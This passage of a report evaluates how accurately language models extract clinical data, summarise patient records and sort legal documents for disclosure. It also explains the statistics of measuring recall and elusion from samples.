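Models also did well in a Stanford clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar the lungs. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2026) compares 12 models with three specialists on ten yes-or-no questions about 100 patients. The specialists averaged 96.2%, and seven of the models did about as well. But in *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) found that a research assistant did much better than the best model on 49 ultrasound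 reports about endometriosis, filling in 98.4% of the fields correctly compared with 86.0%.

| Study | What the model read | What it had to produce | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheson and colleagues | Selected documents from a hospital chart | Answers to 232 registry questions | 98% agreement | 89.6% correct |
| Dickerson and colleagues | Passages from charts of about 3,100 pages | A list of cancer drugs | 0.95 overlap | 0.91 overlap |
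| *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* | One clinic note of about 1,800 words | Ten yes-or-no answers | 96.2% correct | 97.5% correct |
| Li and colleagues | One ultrasound report | 185 fields | 98.4% correct | 86.0% correct |

The choice of model doesn't explain the contrast between the last two rows. Li and colleagues' best model, gpt-oss-20b, is small enough to run on a personal computer, and the same model scored 97.0% on the lung notes. But the lung task was a yes-or-no question, while many of the ultrasound fields required the model to choose the right term from a list. When the lung researchers used the same notes to ask gpt-oss-20b which type of lung disease each patient had, its accuracy fell to 88.0%.

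The lung researchers had also tested their yes-or-no prompts on notes from ten other patients, adding rules until every answer was right. One rule specified which section of the note the model should use if two sections conflicted. They did not refine the question about the type of disease in this way, which may account for some of its lower score.

Conflicts between sources affect accuracy at least as much as the length of the record. Li and colleagues' model got 97.3% of dates right, but timing was the worst category in the heart registry. A single ultrasound report has little room for conflicting dates, whereas a hospital stay produces many timestamps. Conflicts can also arise within one note. In the lung clinic, models did worst at judging whether a patient's breathing symptoms had got worse, because doctors had copied forward old text about an increased cough and then described the patient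 as stable.

Some of the studies also had easier scoring rules than the heart registry, which needed the exact time of arrival. Dickerson and colleagues counted a date as correct if it fell within 90 days of the oncologist's, which is sensible for research on survival over many years. When they narrowed the window to 30 days, one model's accuracy on the date of metastatic recurrence fell from 96% to 82%.

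Whether a model reaches "human-level accuracy" also depends on which people it is compared with. Oncologists outperformed the models on cancer drugs, while research coordinators did worse than all four models tested. Similarly, *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) reports that models reading stroke procedure reports agreed more closely with medical experts than with hospital staff who had no clinical training. In the lung study, the three specialists were scored against a consensus they had reached themselves, which inflated their scores.

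Some fields are hard for people as well as models. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports that the best model scored 0.48 at identifying why a doctor had requested a pathology test, about the same as the agreement between two human readers (0.47). On whether a melanoma report had been revised, however, the model scored 0.30, while the readers' agreement was 0.59. A hospital can learn which fields are also hard for people only by having two people extract data from the same records.

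Errors in individual charts may matter less to a researcher who studies the whole group. Dickerson and colleagues calculated median survival from the oncologists' data and from the models', and got 78.2 months both times. The results agreed less closely when they compared patients by hormone receptor status. In the oncologists' data, patients whose tumours lacked hormone receptors had 1.86 times the risk of the others (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.93). In the best model's data, they had 1.66 times the risk (0.91 to 3.00). The two estimates are close, but a researcher with only the model's data could not have ruled out that the risk was the same in both groups.

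### A second model as auditor

Because models rarely abstain, some researchers use a second model to find doubtful answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Clinical Abstraction in Pulmonary Embolism Registries* (Alwakeel, Buck and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 reports of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and Phi-4, a smaller model from another developer, each labelled every report for findings such as the presence of a clot, its location and signs of strain on the heart. The workflow accepted the labels on which both models agreed and sent the rest to a person.

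The models disagreed on 3% to 4% of the labels. Each report has many labels, so 17% to 26% of reports contained at least one disagreement. The reviewers' workload therefore depends on whether they check only the disputed label or reread the whole report. When both models found a clot, they were right at least 95% of the time, and when both found none, at least 98% of the time. For the other findings, they were right at least 90% of the time when both marked the finding present and at least 95% when both marked it absent.

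The second model, Phi-4, could not have replaced the human reviewer. In the Duke half of the reports, Phi-4 was wrong in 57% to 70% of the disagreements, depending on the version of Llama, so letting it overrule the first model would have added errors. In the other half, most disagreements occurred because one of the models had produced output in a format that the software could not read.

The models disagreed on roughly 4% of labels. Alwakeel and colleagues conclude that the method keeps the remaining error below 4%, but the disagreement rate doesn't limit how often the models make the same mistake. If 10% of the agreed positive labels for a finding are wrong, no person will see those errors.

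Rare findings are a particular concern because two models that always answered "absent" would still be right nearly every time. When the researchers used Gemma 3 as the auditor instead, it and Llama never agreed on a positive label for several rare findings, including saddle embolus (a large clot that straddles the fork of the main lung artery), so every label the pair accepted for those findings was "absent".

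In *Clinical Intent Extraction* (2026), human reviewers confirmed 88.4% of the labels on which the models had agreed and 60.4% of those on which they had disagreed. Disagreement is therefore useful for deciding which labels people should spend their time on. But a rule that automatically accepted every label the models agreed on would have included the roughly one in nine that reviewers overturned.

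### Screening patients

Hospitals also use models to answer the same question from many patients' charts, such as whether a patient might benefit from hospice care. Stanford had seven of these programs, which Shah and colleagues call automations, in routine use by early 2026. Each uses a fixed prompt and a fixed selection of data. When the model flags a patient, a clinician who opens the flag can record whether it was right.

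Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice flags on which they gave feedback, and with 77.9% of the flags for surgical co-management, in which a hospital physician helps care for a surgical patient with other medical problems. Only about 20% of the confirmed hospice candidates received a referral to inpatient hospice care, and the co-management service saw half of its confirmed candidates.

Stanford designed its automation for finding infections after surgery to flag generously, with a target of one confirmed infection for every ten flags. At that rate, reviewers read nine unnecessary charts for each infection, which is tedious, but the hospital has decided that this is better than missing infections. The 10% target and the 81% agreement on hospice reflect different choices about which error to tolerate, so comparing them doesn't show which automation works better.

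All these percentages measure precision, not recall, because clinicians gave feedback only on the flags. Stanford's clinicians also label a set of test charts for each new automation, and that set could be used to measure recall if it included enough patients who should have been flagged.

The unknown recall matters most for an automation that identifies patients who could move to a less intensive unit. It spares case managers from reviewing about 120 charts a day, or roughly four hours of work at two minutes a chart. Shah and colleagues value the labour saved at about $100,000 a year and the extra revenue from freeing hospital beds at more than $2.4 million. They have no accuracy figure for the automation because it began before the hospital collected feedback consistently. If the model overlooks a patient who could move, that patient may stay in an acute bed longer than necessary, and no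 case manager will have read the chart.

### Checking 719 summaries

Stanford's clinicians can also ask questions about a patient's record in a chat window, which became available to about 7,000 of them in September 2025. In the first three months, about 30% of the queries asked for a summary. Shah and colleagues checked 719 of those summaries against the records and found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary.

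The unsupported claims were either hallucinations, which have no basis in the record, or inaccuracies, which contradict it. For example, a procedure that appears nowhere in the chart is a hallucination, and a laboratory value of 5.0 where the chart has 3.5 is an inaccuracy. The average summary had 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. About half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the others must have averaged considerably more than the overall mean.

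Software, not clinicians, audited these 719 summaries. It cut each summary and the patient's record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters. For each piece of the summary, it retrieved up to 200 pieces of the record that were closest in meaning. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked whether the retrieved text supported each clinically relevant fact in the summary, and sorted unsupported facts into the two groups.

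People examined errors from a pilot in July 2025, when the average was a similar 2.49. The model's most common errors were putting events in the wrong order, confusing numbers such as laboratory results, and attributing actions to the wrong person. It also misread the overall purpose of a patient's care, for example by describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. A reader who knows the patient might notice that last mistake at once, but would have to open the record to catch a wrong number.

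The figure of 2.33 may be too high. The 200 retrieved pieces hold at most about 16,000 words, so the checker could label a true statement a hallucination because its source was elsewhere in a very long chart. Doctors also routinely draw conclusions that no single note states, and *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that a checker that demands explicit support will count sound clinical inferences as hallucinations. Shah and colleagues told their checker to reject any fact that could be inferred only with outside knowledge.

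AI checkers also make mistakes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system in which one model checks another's answers about heart-treatment guidelines. Only about half of the checker's objections were real errors (45% to 51%, depending on the version), and two independent checkers agreed only moderately. Guidelines differ from charts, so these percentages don't apply to Stanford's audit, but they are a good reason to have clinicians review a sample of the checker's findings.

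The figure could also be too low, since a checker can accept a false claim, and it leaves out omissions because the check starts from the summary. The average is also hard to interpret because it doesn't account for the number of claims in a summary. Two unsupported claims are a poor result in a summary of ten claims but a fairly good one in a summary of a hundred. A misattributed note also counts the same as a wrong drug dose. The checker was instructed to rate the possible harm from 1 to 5, but Shah and colleagues report only the counts.

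Feedback from users can't fill these gaps. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users rated its responses. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortage in a record-based system at an academic medical center, where users rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Residents used the system often but rarely left ratings. A thumbs-down may only mean that the user disliked the format of a correct answer, and users can't report errors they don't notice.

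Duke has stronger evidence that its tool, Scout, helps. In a randomised trial across seven specialties, clinicians did tasks with and without Scout, and evaluators judged the results without knowing whether it had been used. According to Yeh and colleagues, Scout cut the time per task by 37.6%. The answers were no less accurate and were more complete, a quality Stanford's audit could not measure.

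A manual review of 187 of Scout's claims found no fabrications. This is encouraging, but with a sample of that size, the true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. The result also can't be compared directly with Stanford's figure of 2.33 unsupported claims, because more than two-thirds of those were inaccuracies rather than fabrications.

Scout made at least one serious type of error. In April 2026, clinicians testing a prompt for discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write about medication could spot the mistake. The clinicians caught it before any affected summary reached a patient's chart. Duke then told the model, first in that prompt and later for every user, to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose.

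## Legal documents: sorting evidence for disclosure

In a lawsuit, each side must give the other the documents that bear on the dispute, a process called discovery in the United States and disclosure in England. In the American version, one side sends written requests, for example for all emails about the marketing of a certain drug, and the other side's lawyers search their client's files for "responsive" documents, meaning those the requests cover. The lawyers may hold back privileged documents, mainly confidential exchanges in which a client seeks or receives legal advice.

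Disclosure relies on each side to search its own files, including for documents that will hurt its case. If the search misses a responsive email, the other side may never learn that it exists. Wrongly marking irrelevant correspondence as responsive wastes reading time and may let the opponent see it. Handing over a privileged letter is usually a much worse mistake, because the opponent can learn from it what the client's lawyers think of the case.

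Large commercial disputes routinely involve hundreds of thousands of documents, and often millions, according to the Law Gazette. Sorting them means making a yes-or-no decision on each document in a fixed collection, so errors are unusually easy to count. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, looked for evidence on how reliable legal AI is and found a robust body of it only for this kind of sorting.

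### Three ways to sort the pile

In technology-assisted review (TAR), software predicts which documents are responsive. The simplest kind uses a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell two groups apart. A lawyer reads a sample of documents and codes each one as responsive or not. The software learns which words are more common in the responsive group, then scores every other document by the words it contains. The lawyers choose a cut-off, and the software flags the documents that score above it. A lower cut-off flags more responsive documents but also more irrelevant ones.

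Continuous active learning trains the software throughout the review rather than in a separate stage beforehand. The software ranks the whole collection using the few examples it has, reviewers code the top documents, and the software uses their decisions to rank the rest again. Cormack and Grossman tested a version that updates the ranking after every decision. Reviewers find many responsive documents at the start and fewer as they go on. They stop when finding another responsive document would take more reading than it is worth.

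With this method, a person reads every document before it goes to the other side, so the reviewers have a lot of influence over the result. If a reviewer marks a responsive document as irrelevant, the other side does not receive it, and the software learns to rank similar documents lower.

A language model can work from written criteria without learning from coded examples. The 2024 paper *Beyond the Bar* describes the first study of this approach in a live legal matter. The researchers gave GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo a review protocol, the long instructions that senior lawyers already write for the people who code documents.

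The guide to Relativity's *aiR for Review*, a widely used tool of this kind, advises lawyers to test and revise their criteria on documents that people have already coded. For each document it finds relevant, the tool gives a written justification, a counterargument and citations to the text, according to Relativity, while a classifier gives only a score.

American courts accepted older kinds of TAR in 2012 and 2015 rulings. As of January 2026, no ruling had declared generative AI a reasonable way to decide which documents are responsive, according to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026). Since then, in a case against LinkedIn, a federal magistrate judge in California has treated the generative AI tool aiR as a form of TAR. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the judge held that courts won't dictate how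 a party uses such a tool unless someone shows a specific deficiency. An opponent who suspects that the tool missed documents therefore needs evidence that it did.

### The Redgrave study

In June 2026, the American law firm Redgrave published a comparison of a language model and a human review team. Its researchers had both review the same 45,004 documents under the same rules. The documents came from a public archive of papers from Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer.

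Robert Keeling, who led the study, describes its demanding rules in *Results Are In*, an article on the website of Relativity, which sells both tools involved. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal requirements on drug marketing and controlled substances. A document that merely mentioned opioid sales did not count.

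For one review, the researchers wrote criteria for aiR, which took about 18 hours of lawyers' time. For the other, 24 reviewers spent 1,123 hours over seven working days using Relativity's active-learning tool. Cimplifi supplied the team, and Redgrave supervised it. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) reports that the reviewers did not know they were part of a study.

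An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results and found 73 responsive. The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals. The counts in the first two rows are derived from the published percentages.

| | Language model | Active learning with 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the sample marked responsive | 224 | 120 |
| Of these, responsive according to the expert | 64 | 47 |
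| Recall | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Human hours | 18 | 1,123 |

The intervals for recall don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In the sample, the language model found 17 more responsive documents than the team did, but it also marked 104 more documents in total, or about six for each extra responsive one. Keeling argues that this is often worthwhile in high-stakes cases, where one missed document can change a party's strategy. But the human team had the higher F1 score, 0.49 to 0.43. Which process did better depends on how much worse it is to miss a responsive document than to hand over an irrelevant one.

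Both elusion rates look low partly because only 7.3% of the sample was responsive. A team that set aside every document would have had an elusion rate of 7.3%.

### Why the team's own check showed 100%

During the review, the human team followed standard practice and sampled the documents it had set aside to check whether it had missed any relevant ones. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that this check indicated a recall of 100%, but the true figure, measured against the expert's random sample of the whole collection, was 64%.

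According to Cormack and Grossman's numbers, the team had read 34,409 documents in the order the software ranked them. These included about 71 of the expert's 73 responsive documents, so almost none were left in the unread remainder. The reviewers had opened about 24 of the missing documents but marked them as not responsive. A check that looks only for documents the software failed to bring up can't find these. The 100% figure was therefore nearly right for the software's ranking but much too high for the whole review.

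Reviewers who carry out such a check may also expect to find nothing. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns of bias when reviewers know that every document they see was originally judged non-responsive. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) avoided this bias by building blind judgements into the review in a case about the collapse of an insurance company.

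The 64% figure comes from one team. Cimplifi calls the study a baseline and says that it adds quality control and expert oversight in ordinary work. A senior lawyer rereading a few hundred of the rejected documents would probably have found the problem. Still, the team used an established method in the normal way, and its own check showed no sign that it had missed a third of the evidence.

### When the expert saw the AI's reasons

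After the blind reading, the researchers showed the expert 151 documents that he had marked as not responsive and the language model had marked as responsive. This time he could see the model's reasons and citations. He changed 10 documents to responsive and 6 to borderline, and kept his original answer on the other 135.

Keeling presents this as a benefit of using AI and people together, since the model led the expert to evidence he had overlooked. If the 10 documents were responsive, the expert's first reading had found only 73 of 83, or 88%, about the same as the recall he measured for the model. The correction would raise the model's precision in the sample only from 29% to 33%, so two-thirds of the documents it marked as responsive would still be errors.

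Cameron is more sceptical. Nobody knows whether the model's reasons were correct or just persuasive, because no second expert settled the disagreements. A fluent explanation with citations could encourage automation bias. The researchers also didn't show the expert any reasons to reject documents that he had called responsive. A fairer test would include reasons for changing his answers in both directions and have an independent expert judge the changes. Until someone runs that test, the 16 changed answers are good evidence that the expert's first reading was imperfect or unstable, but weak evidence that the model improved it.

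### The reanalysis

Cormack and Grossman obtained the data from Redgrave and published a reanalysis in October 2026. Their main objection is that the two recall figures describe different tasks, because contract lawyers had filtered the active-learning tool's output but not the language model's.

The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert called responsive, so no software could have achieved a recall much above 64% with these lawyers making the final decision. Cormack and Grossman therefore calculated the recall of both tools with the lawyers' decisions and without them:

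| Who makes the final decision | Language model | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97.2% |

Redgrave had compared the 88% with the 64%. Within each row, active learning, the older tool, has higher recall than the language model. Cormack and Grossman conclude that the language model is comparable but not superior.

The 97.2% recall is less impressive than it seems, because a party would have to hand over all 34,409 documents that the reviewers had read, or 76% of the collection, to reach it. Picking 76% of the documents at random would give a recall of about 76%. The language model reached 88% recall while marking only about 22% of the collection. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that using active learning in this way would probably cost too much to be reasonable.

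Their better evidence comes from a method called scalable continuous active learning (S-CAL). People code only a sample of the documents, and the software labels the rest. They trained it on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, leaving out the expert's 1,000 documents, and repeated the process 20 times. On average, it performed about as well as the language model at both settings they examined. Unlike the language model, it also estimates how recall and precision change with the cut-off, so lawyers can choose one that suits the case.

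S-CAL also agreed with the expert more closely than its teachers did. This is less strange than it sounds. If reviewers make careless mistakes that follow no pattern, a classifier trained on their decisions can learn what most of them have in common without copying the mistakes. Cormack and Grossman measured agreement by overlap, as Dickerson and colleagues did with drug lists, so two identical sets of responsive documents would score 1:

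| Compared with the expert | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Language model, strict setting | 0.421 |
| S-CAL | 0.361 |
| Contract lawyers | 0.322 |
| Language model, liberal setting | 0.275 |

The language model's two settings are at opposite ends of the table. The study's 88% recall comes from the liberal setting, which counts documents in the tool's "marginal" and "error" categories as responsive. The strict setting counts only "responsive" and "highly responsive" documents, and it agreed best with the expert. These differences are uncertain because the sample had only 73 responsive documents. In earlier studies, pairs of professional reviewers had agreement scores between 0.158 and 0.350, so the contract lawyers in this case were not unusually bad. They may have understood a difficult rule differently from the expert, and whoever wrote the model's criteria may have understood it more as the expert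 did.

### What the dispute settles

Redgrave's comparison is of some use to a client who wants to know which complete process comes closer to an expert's judgement and how much labour it takes. The language model found more of the evidence with about one-sixtieth of the human hours. But the comparison does not show that language models are better than older software at finding documents, because most of the gap came from the human readers.

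Cormack and Grossman invented continuous active learning, so they also have a stake in the dispute. Their cost comparison is incomplete. S-CAL runs in seconds on an ordinary computer once the documents are prepared, but someone has to code 2,000 of them first. At the 24-person team's pace, that would take roughly 50 to 65 hours, compared with the 18 hours Redgrave's lawyers spent on the language model. Contract lawyers may cost less per hour, and the price of running aiR is unclear, since Relativity would not tell Cormack and Grossman how much use a subscription includes or what extra use costs. In Robinson's *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026), 23 respondents gave per-document prices for both generative AI review and review by on-site lawyers, and 18 of them put generative AI in a lower price band.

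Redgrave's documents were a small part of a 1.4-million-document collection. With ordinary active learning, the amount of reading grows with the number of responsive documents, so reviewing the whole collection could take about ten times the work. Writing criteria or training S-CAL would still take about the same human effort.

The study covers one case, one team of reviewers and one attempt at writing criteria. Opioid litigation has also been heavily publicised, so a language model may have learned a good deal about it in training. It would not have that background knowledge for an obscure contract dispute. A sceptical 2025 article in the National Law Review makes the similar point that general knowledge helps little when the answer depends on names, dates and issues specific to the case.

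Some of the same people had already argued about human reviewers. In 2020, Keeling and colleagues published data to show that lawyers' review significantly improves the quality of the documents a party hands over. Grossman and Cormack replied in *Reaffirming the Superiority* that human screening increases precision at the expense of recall. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues rejected their criticism in *Humans Against the Machines*. The Redgrave data fit Grossman and Cormack's description well. The contract lawyers raised the precision of active learning from about 9% to 39% but lowered its recall from 97% to 64%.

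Keeling and his co-authors do not appear to have answered the reanalysis in writing. At a panel on the study in August, before the reanalysis came out, the search specialist Jeremy Pickens argued that sampling and validation matter more than the choice of technology, according to his employer, Elevate (2026). The Redgrave data support this view. Recall for the same active-learning review could be reported as 100%, 97% or 64%, depending on which documents the sample covered and whether the reviewers' decisions counted.

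### Relevance and issues in 1,600 documents

Keeling also led an earlier test of aiR with Mangum and colleagues, reported in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*. They compared the tool's decisions on 1,600 documents from a client's past legal matter with those of the human reviewers. In the published version, recall was 83.9% and precision was 84.7%.

The recall is close to the Redgrave result, but the precision is three times as high. This may reflect a higher proportion of relevant documents rather than a better tool. If half of the 1,600 documents were relevant, the tool would have wrongly flagged about 15% of the irrelevant ones. At a prevalence of 7.3%, as in the Redgrave study, the same error rates would give a precision of about 30%, almost exactly the Redgrave result. The reference standards also differed, with the earlier test measuring agreement with ordinary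 reviewers and the Redgrave study measuring agreement with an expert.

Keeling attributes some of the low precision in the Redgrave study to low prevalence. Low prevalence does reduce precision, but high precision is still possible. Cormack and Grossman point to a 2009 evaluation on 569,034 emails, in which between 0.3% and 1.5% of the emails were relevant to each topic. Its best-known TAR results had precision between 67% and 88%, with recall between 69% and 87%. Those systems must have wrongly flagged far fewer than 1% of the irrelevant emails, whereas aiR wrongly flagged about 17% of the irrelevant documents in the Redgrave sample. The opioid rule may have been much harder to apply.

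The 1,600-document study also tested issue coding, in which reviewers label a relevant document with the subjects it concerns. The results were more mixed. They varied with the type of document, and accuracy often depended on the nuances of the issue. A lawyer therefore can't use the single recall figure to predict how well the tool will label, for example, the documents about one disputed payment.

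Lawyers use issue labels to prepare their case, often on documents they have received from the other side. EDRM's *Case Study* (2025) describes a team that had 7,100 documents on one broad issue and needed to sort them by narrower legal and business questions. Senior lawyers wrote and refined the instructions, and the AI sorted the documents. Documents like these resemble one another, so the AI has to make finer distinctions than in a search for anything relevant. If it labels a document wrongly, the lawyer preparing that part of the case may never open it, even though it is still in the collection.

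### Summaries and chronologies

All these tests measure whether the AI labelled documents correctly. Lawyers also use AI to summarise documents, write chronologies of a dispute and describe what a witness said. Cameron points out that the Redgrave study tested none of these uses, although the same software licence often covers them. A buyer might easily assume that a tool with 88% recall also writes reliable summaries.

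Williams gives three reasons why generated text is harder to measure. Checking a text can take as much work as writing it. Each text is different, so a verdict on one may not apply to the next. And an error rate is not always the right standard, because one invented case in a court filing can be a serious failure even if everything else is correct.

The second reason is weaker than the others. One summary isn't representative of all summaries, but researchers can estimate an average error rate by checking many, as Stanford did with its 719 patient summaries. This is difficult because each document needs its own answer key.

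Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, from February 2025, shows one way to make such a key. Law firms supplied documents, questions and the facts that a good answer should contain. Four commercial AI tools and a group of independent lawyers then did the tasks. The lawyers thought it was ordinary client work. An AI judge checked whether each expected fact was present:

| Task | Facts checked | Lawyers | AI tools |
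|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a document | 197 | 50.3% | 58.9% to 77.2% |
| Answering questions about a court transcript | 54 | 53.7% | 64.8% to 77.8% |
| Writing a chronology | 118 | 80.2% | 66.9% to 80.2% |

The AI tools did very well on summaries, but the scoring favoured long answers. A summary gained credit for each expected fact and apparently lost none for false ones. The lawyers wrote the shortest answers, often without knowing who would read them or why. Their score of 50% may partly reflect a different idea of what a summary is for. Vendors could withdraw from a task before publication, and one withdrew from the chronology task. The tools date from 2024 and today's models are much stronger, so the scores are now more useful as an example of method than as a guide to current performance.

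An answer can cite a real page and still be wrong. One question asked how many lawyers represented Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, when she gave evidence in 2017. Page 2 of the transcript lists three lawyers for her and others for the company. On page 14, two of the company's lawyers say that they also represent her as chief executive, which makes five. Only one of the AI tools answered correctly. One respondent answered three and cited page 2. A reviewer who checked that page would have found three lawyers listed for Holmes and might well have approved the answer.

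The chronologies were also much easier to compile than those in a real dispute, because each came from a single document. In practice, a lawyer may need to combine thousands of emails, decide which events matter and notice when two accounts of a meeting conflict. Even for a five-page labour tribunal decision, the average score was only 78%, and scores tended to be lower for long documents.

*LexKairos* (2026) tests a narrower part of the task with material from 500 civil cases. An AI model extracted events and dates, and the researchers then used database queries to generate questions about them, such as which of two events came first or how much time passed between them. This method produces many questions with definite answers with little manual work. But a model could answer all of them correctly and still leave the most important meeting out of a chronology, because each question already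 specifies which events to consider. An error in the initial extraction could also end up in the answer key.

### Privilege

Privilege calls are easier to test than summaries because the main question has a yes-or-no answer. Lawyers could have an expert code a random sample for privilege, then calculate recall and precision. The Redgrave study did not do this. Many lawyers still don't trust software to identify privileged documents. Marra explains in *Generative AI for Privilege Review* that TAR has been less effective at finding privileged documents than responsive ones, so many teams still have people review documents for privilege one at a time.

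Privilege often depends on facts outside the document. An email from a company's lawyer may give legal advice or discuss something unrelated. A message that contains no legal terms may be privileged because it passes on a lawyer's advice, and a privileged message may lose its protection if someone forwards it to an outsider. A model given one email at a time may have no information about who the people are or where the message went next.

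*To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) measures how well a language model finds one type of privileged material in government records. American law lets agencies withhold some of their internal deliberations when a citizen requests documents. The model decided, sentence by sentence, whether this exemption applied. The researchers used Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, because agencies often can't send unreleased records to an outside company.

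The best of the eight prompting methods tested asked the model to reason step by step and gave it examples based on earlier errors. It outperformed previous classifiers on recall and on F2, a score like F1 that gives more weight to recall. Prioritizing recall makes sense when a missed sentence could reveal protected material, but it tolerates more false alarms, each of which hides a sentence that the public has a right to read.

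The result doesn't apply directly to privilege in lawsuits, where the question is usually whether a client was seeking legal advice and kept the exchange confidential. Lawyers must also often give the other side a log that describes each document they withhold and justifies the claim of privilege without revealing the advice. A model could therefore label every document correctly and still write a log entry that reveals the advice, and recall and precision would not measure that error.

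## Measuring what the first pass missed

Reviewers find false alarms in their ordinary work because they open every flagged item, but normally nobody opens the discarded items, which include the misses. A team can therefore know its precision to within a few percentage points and have almost no idea of its recall.

People are also bad at estimating how much a search has missed. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals ran keyword searches on documents about a train accident. They stopped when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%. About 79% of what they retrieved was relevant, and people often mistake high precision for a sign of high recall.

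### From elusion to recall

The obvious way to measure what the first pass missed is to estimate elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, from a random sample. The figure is easy to misread because even a small share of a huge discard pile can be many relevant documents.

Ahmadia and colleagues, several of whom work for Relativity, give an example with a million documents, of which 10% are responsive. The review selects 100,000 documents, and 55,000 of them are responsive. A sample of the 900,000 discarded documents puts elusion at 5%, which means the review missed 45,000 responsive documents. Recall is therefore 55,000 out of 100,000 responsive documents, or 55%, though a hasty reader might infer 95% from the elusion figure.

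Recall equals *F* / (*F* + *eD*), where *F* is the number of sought items found, *D* is the size of the discard pile and *e* is elusion. Judging recall from an elusion figure therefore requires both *F* and *D*. If elusion is 1% and the pile holds 900,000 documents, the team has missed 9,000 sought documents. A team that found 91,000 would have a recall of 91%, while one that found 1,000 would have a recall of 10%.

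### Ten documents in a sample of 1,500

Estimates from a sample are also uncertain, especially when the items sought are rare. In a second example from Ahmadia and colleagues, an early sample suggests that 2% of 500,000 documents, or 10,000, are responsive. The review marks 8,500 documents as responsive and discards the other 491,500. Lawyers then read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 10 responsive ones.

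Elusion is therefore about 0.67%, so the review missed about 3,290 relevant documents and had a recall of 67%. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from roughly 41% to 83%. (The method used to calculate such an interval would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples.) This interval is too wide for the lawyers to tell whether the review was good or poor, even after substantial reading.

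The interval is wide because the estimate depends on only ten responsive documents in the sample. Each stands for about 328 documents in the pile, or 3.3 percentage points of recall. If the sample had happened to contain five, the estimate would have been 84%, and with fifteen it would have been 51%.

The example also treats the total of 10,000 as known, although it came from a sample too. A better calculation would estimate directly how many responsive documents the review found. The example implies a precision of 79%. If the lawyers also checked several hundred of the 8,500 selected documents and found that 79% were responsive, the review would have found about 6,700 responsive documents. With the same range of possible misses, recall would be between about 53% and 80%. That range is still wide, but it is narrower than the original and doesn't depend on a guess about the total.

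### Why 385 documents are not enough

Lawyers often use a sample of 385 documents because it is supposed to give a margin of error of five points with 95% confidence. The number comes from the standard formula for estimating a share, 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05². It is correct for estimating what share of all documents is responsive. But recall is a share of the responsive documents only, so, as Ahmadia and colleagues point out, the sample has to contain 385 responsive documents. The rarer they are, the more documents someone has to read to get that many:

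| Prevalence | Sought items in a sample of 385 | Sought items in a sample of 2,400 | Sample needed to get 385 sought items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 96 | 600 | 1,540 |
| 10% | 39 | 240 | 3,850 |
| 2% | 8 | 48 | 19,250 |

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents may identify a major failure but can't guarantee success. Practitioners usually quote a margin of two points for a sample of 2,400, but the table shows that at 2% prevalence the margin on recall can be as large as 14 points. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest reading 1,000 to 3,000 documents or more when prevalence is below 10%. By their own rule, even 3,000 is far too few at 2% prevalence, because only about 60 of them would be responsive.

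Random sampling is impractical for very rare targets. In the marsh deer survey, about 0.6% of the photographs showed a deer. A random sample would need about 66,000 photographs to include 385 with deer, but the whole survey had only 39,798. The biologists could measure the detector's recall because people had already searched every photograph.

### What a clean sample proves

Even if reviewers find no misses in the discard sample, the pile may still contain some. If misses make up a share *p* of the pile, the chance that a random sample of *n* items contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which gives the "rule of three". If a sample of 150 contains no misses, the team can be 95% confident that elusion is at most about 2%, and with a sample of 300 the limit is about 1%. The same rule gives the 1.6% upper limit for fabrications in Duke's check of 187 claims.

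A limit of 2% can provide almost no assurance. In the example with 500,000 documents, 2% of the discard pile is 9,830 documents, which is almost all of the 10,000 responsive ones. A sample of 150 with no misses could therefore come from a review that had found almost none of the responsive documents. To show with the same confidence that recall was at least 75%, the lawyers would need a sample of about 590 documents with no misses.

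Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that people who evaluate their own work have an incentive to use small samples, which are less likely to turn up a miss. At an elusion of 0.67%, a sample of 100 would contain no misses about half the time, and the team could then report 100% recall. If the report must also give the confidence interval, a small sample no longer helps the team, because it produces a wider interval.

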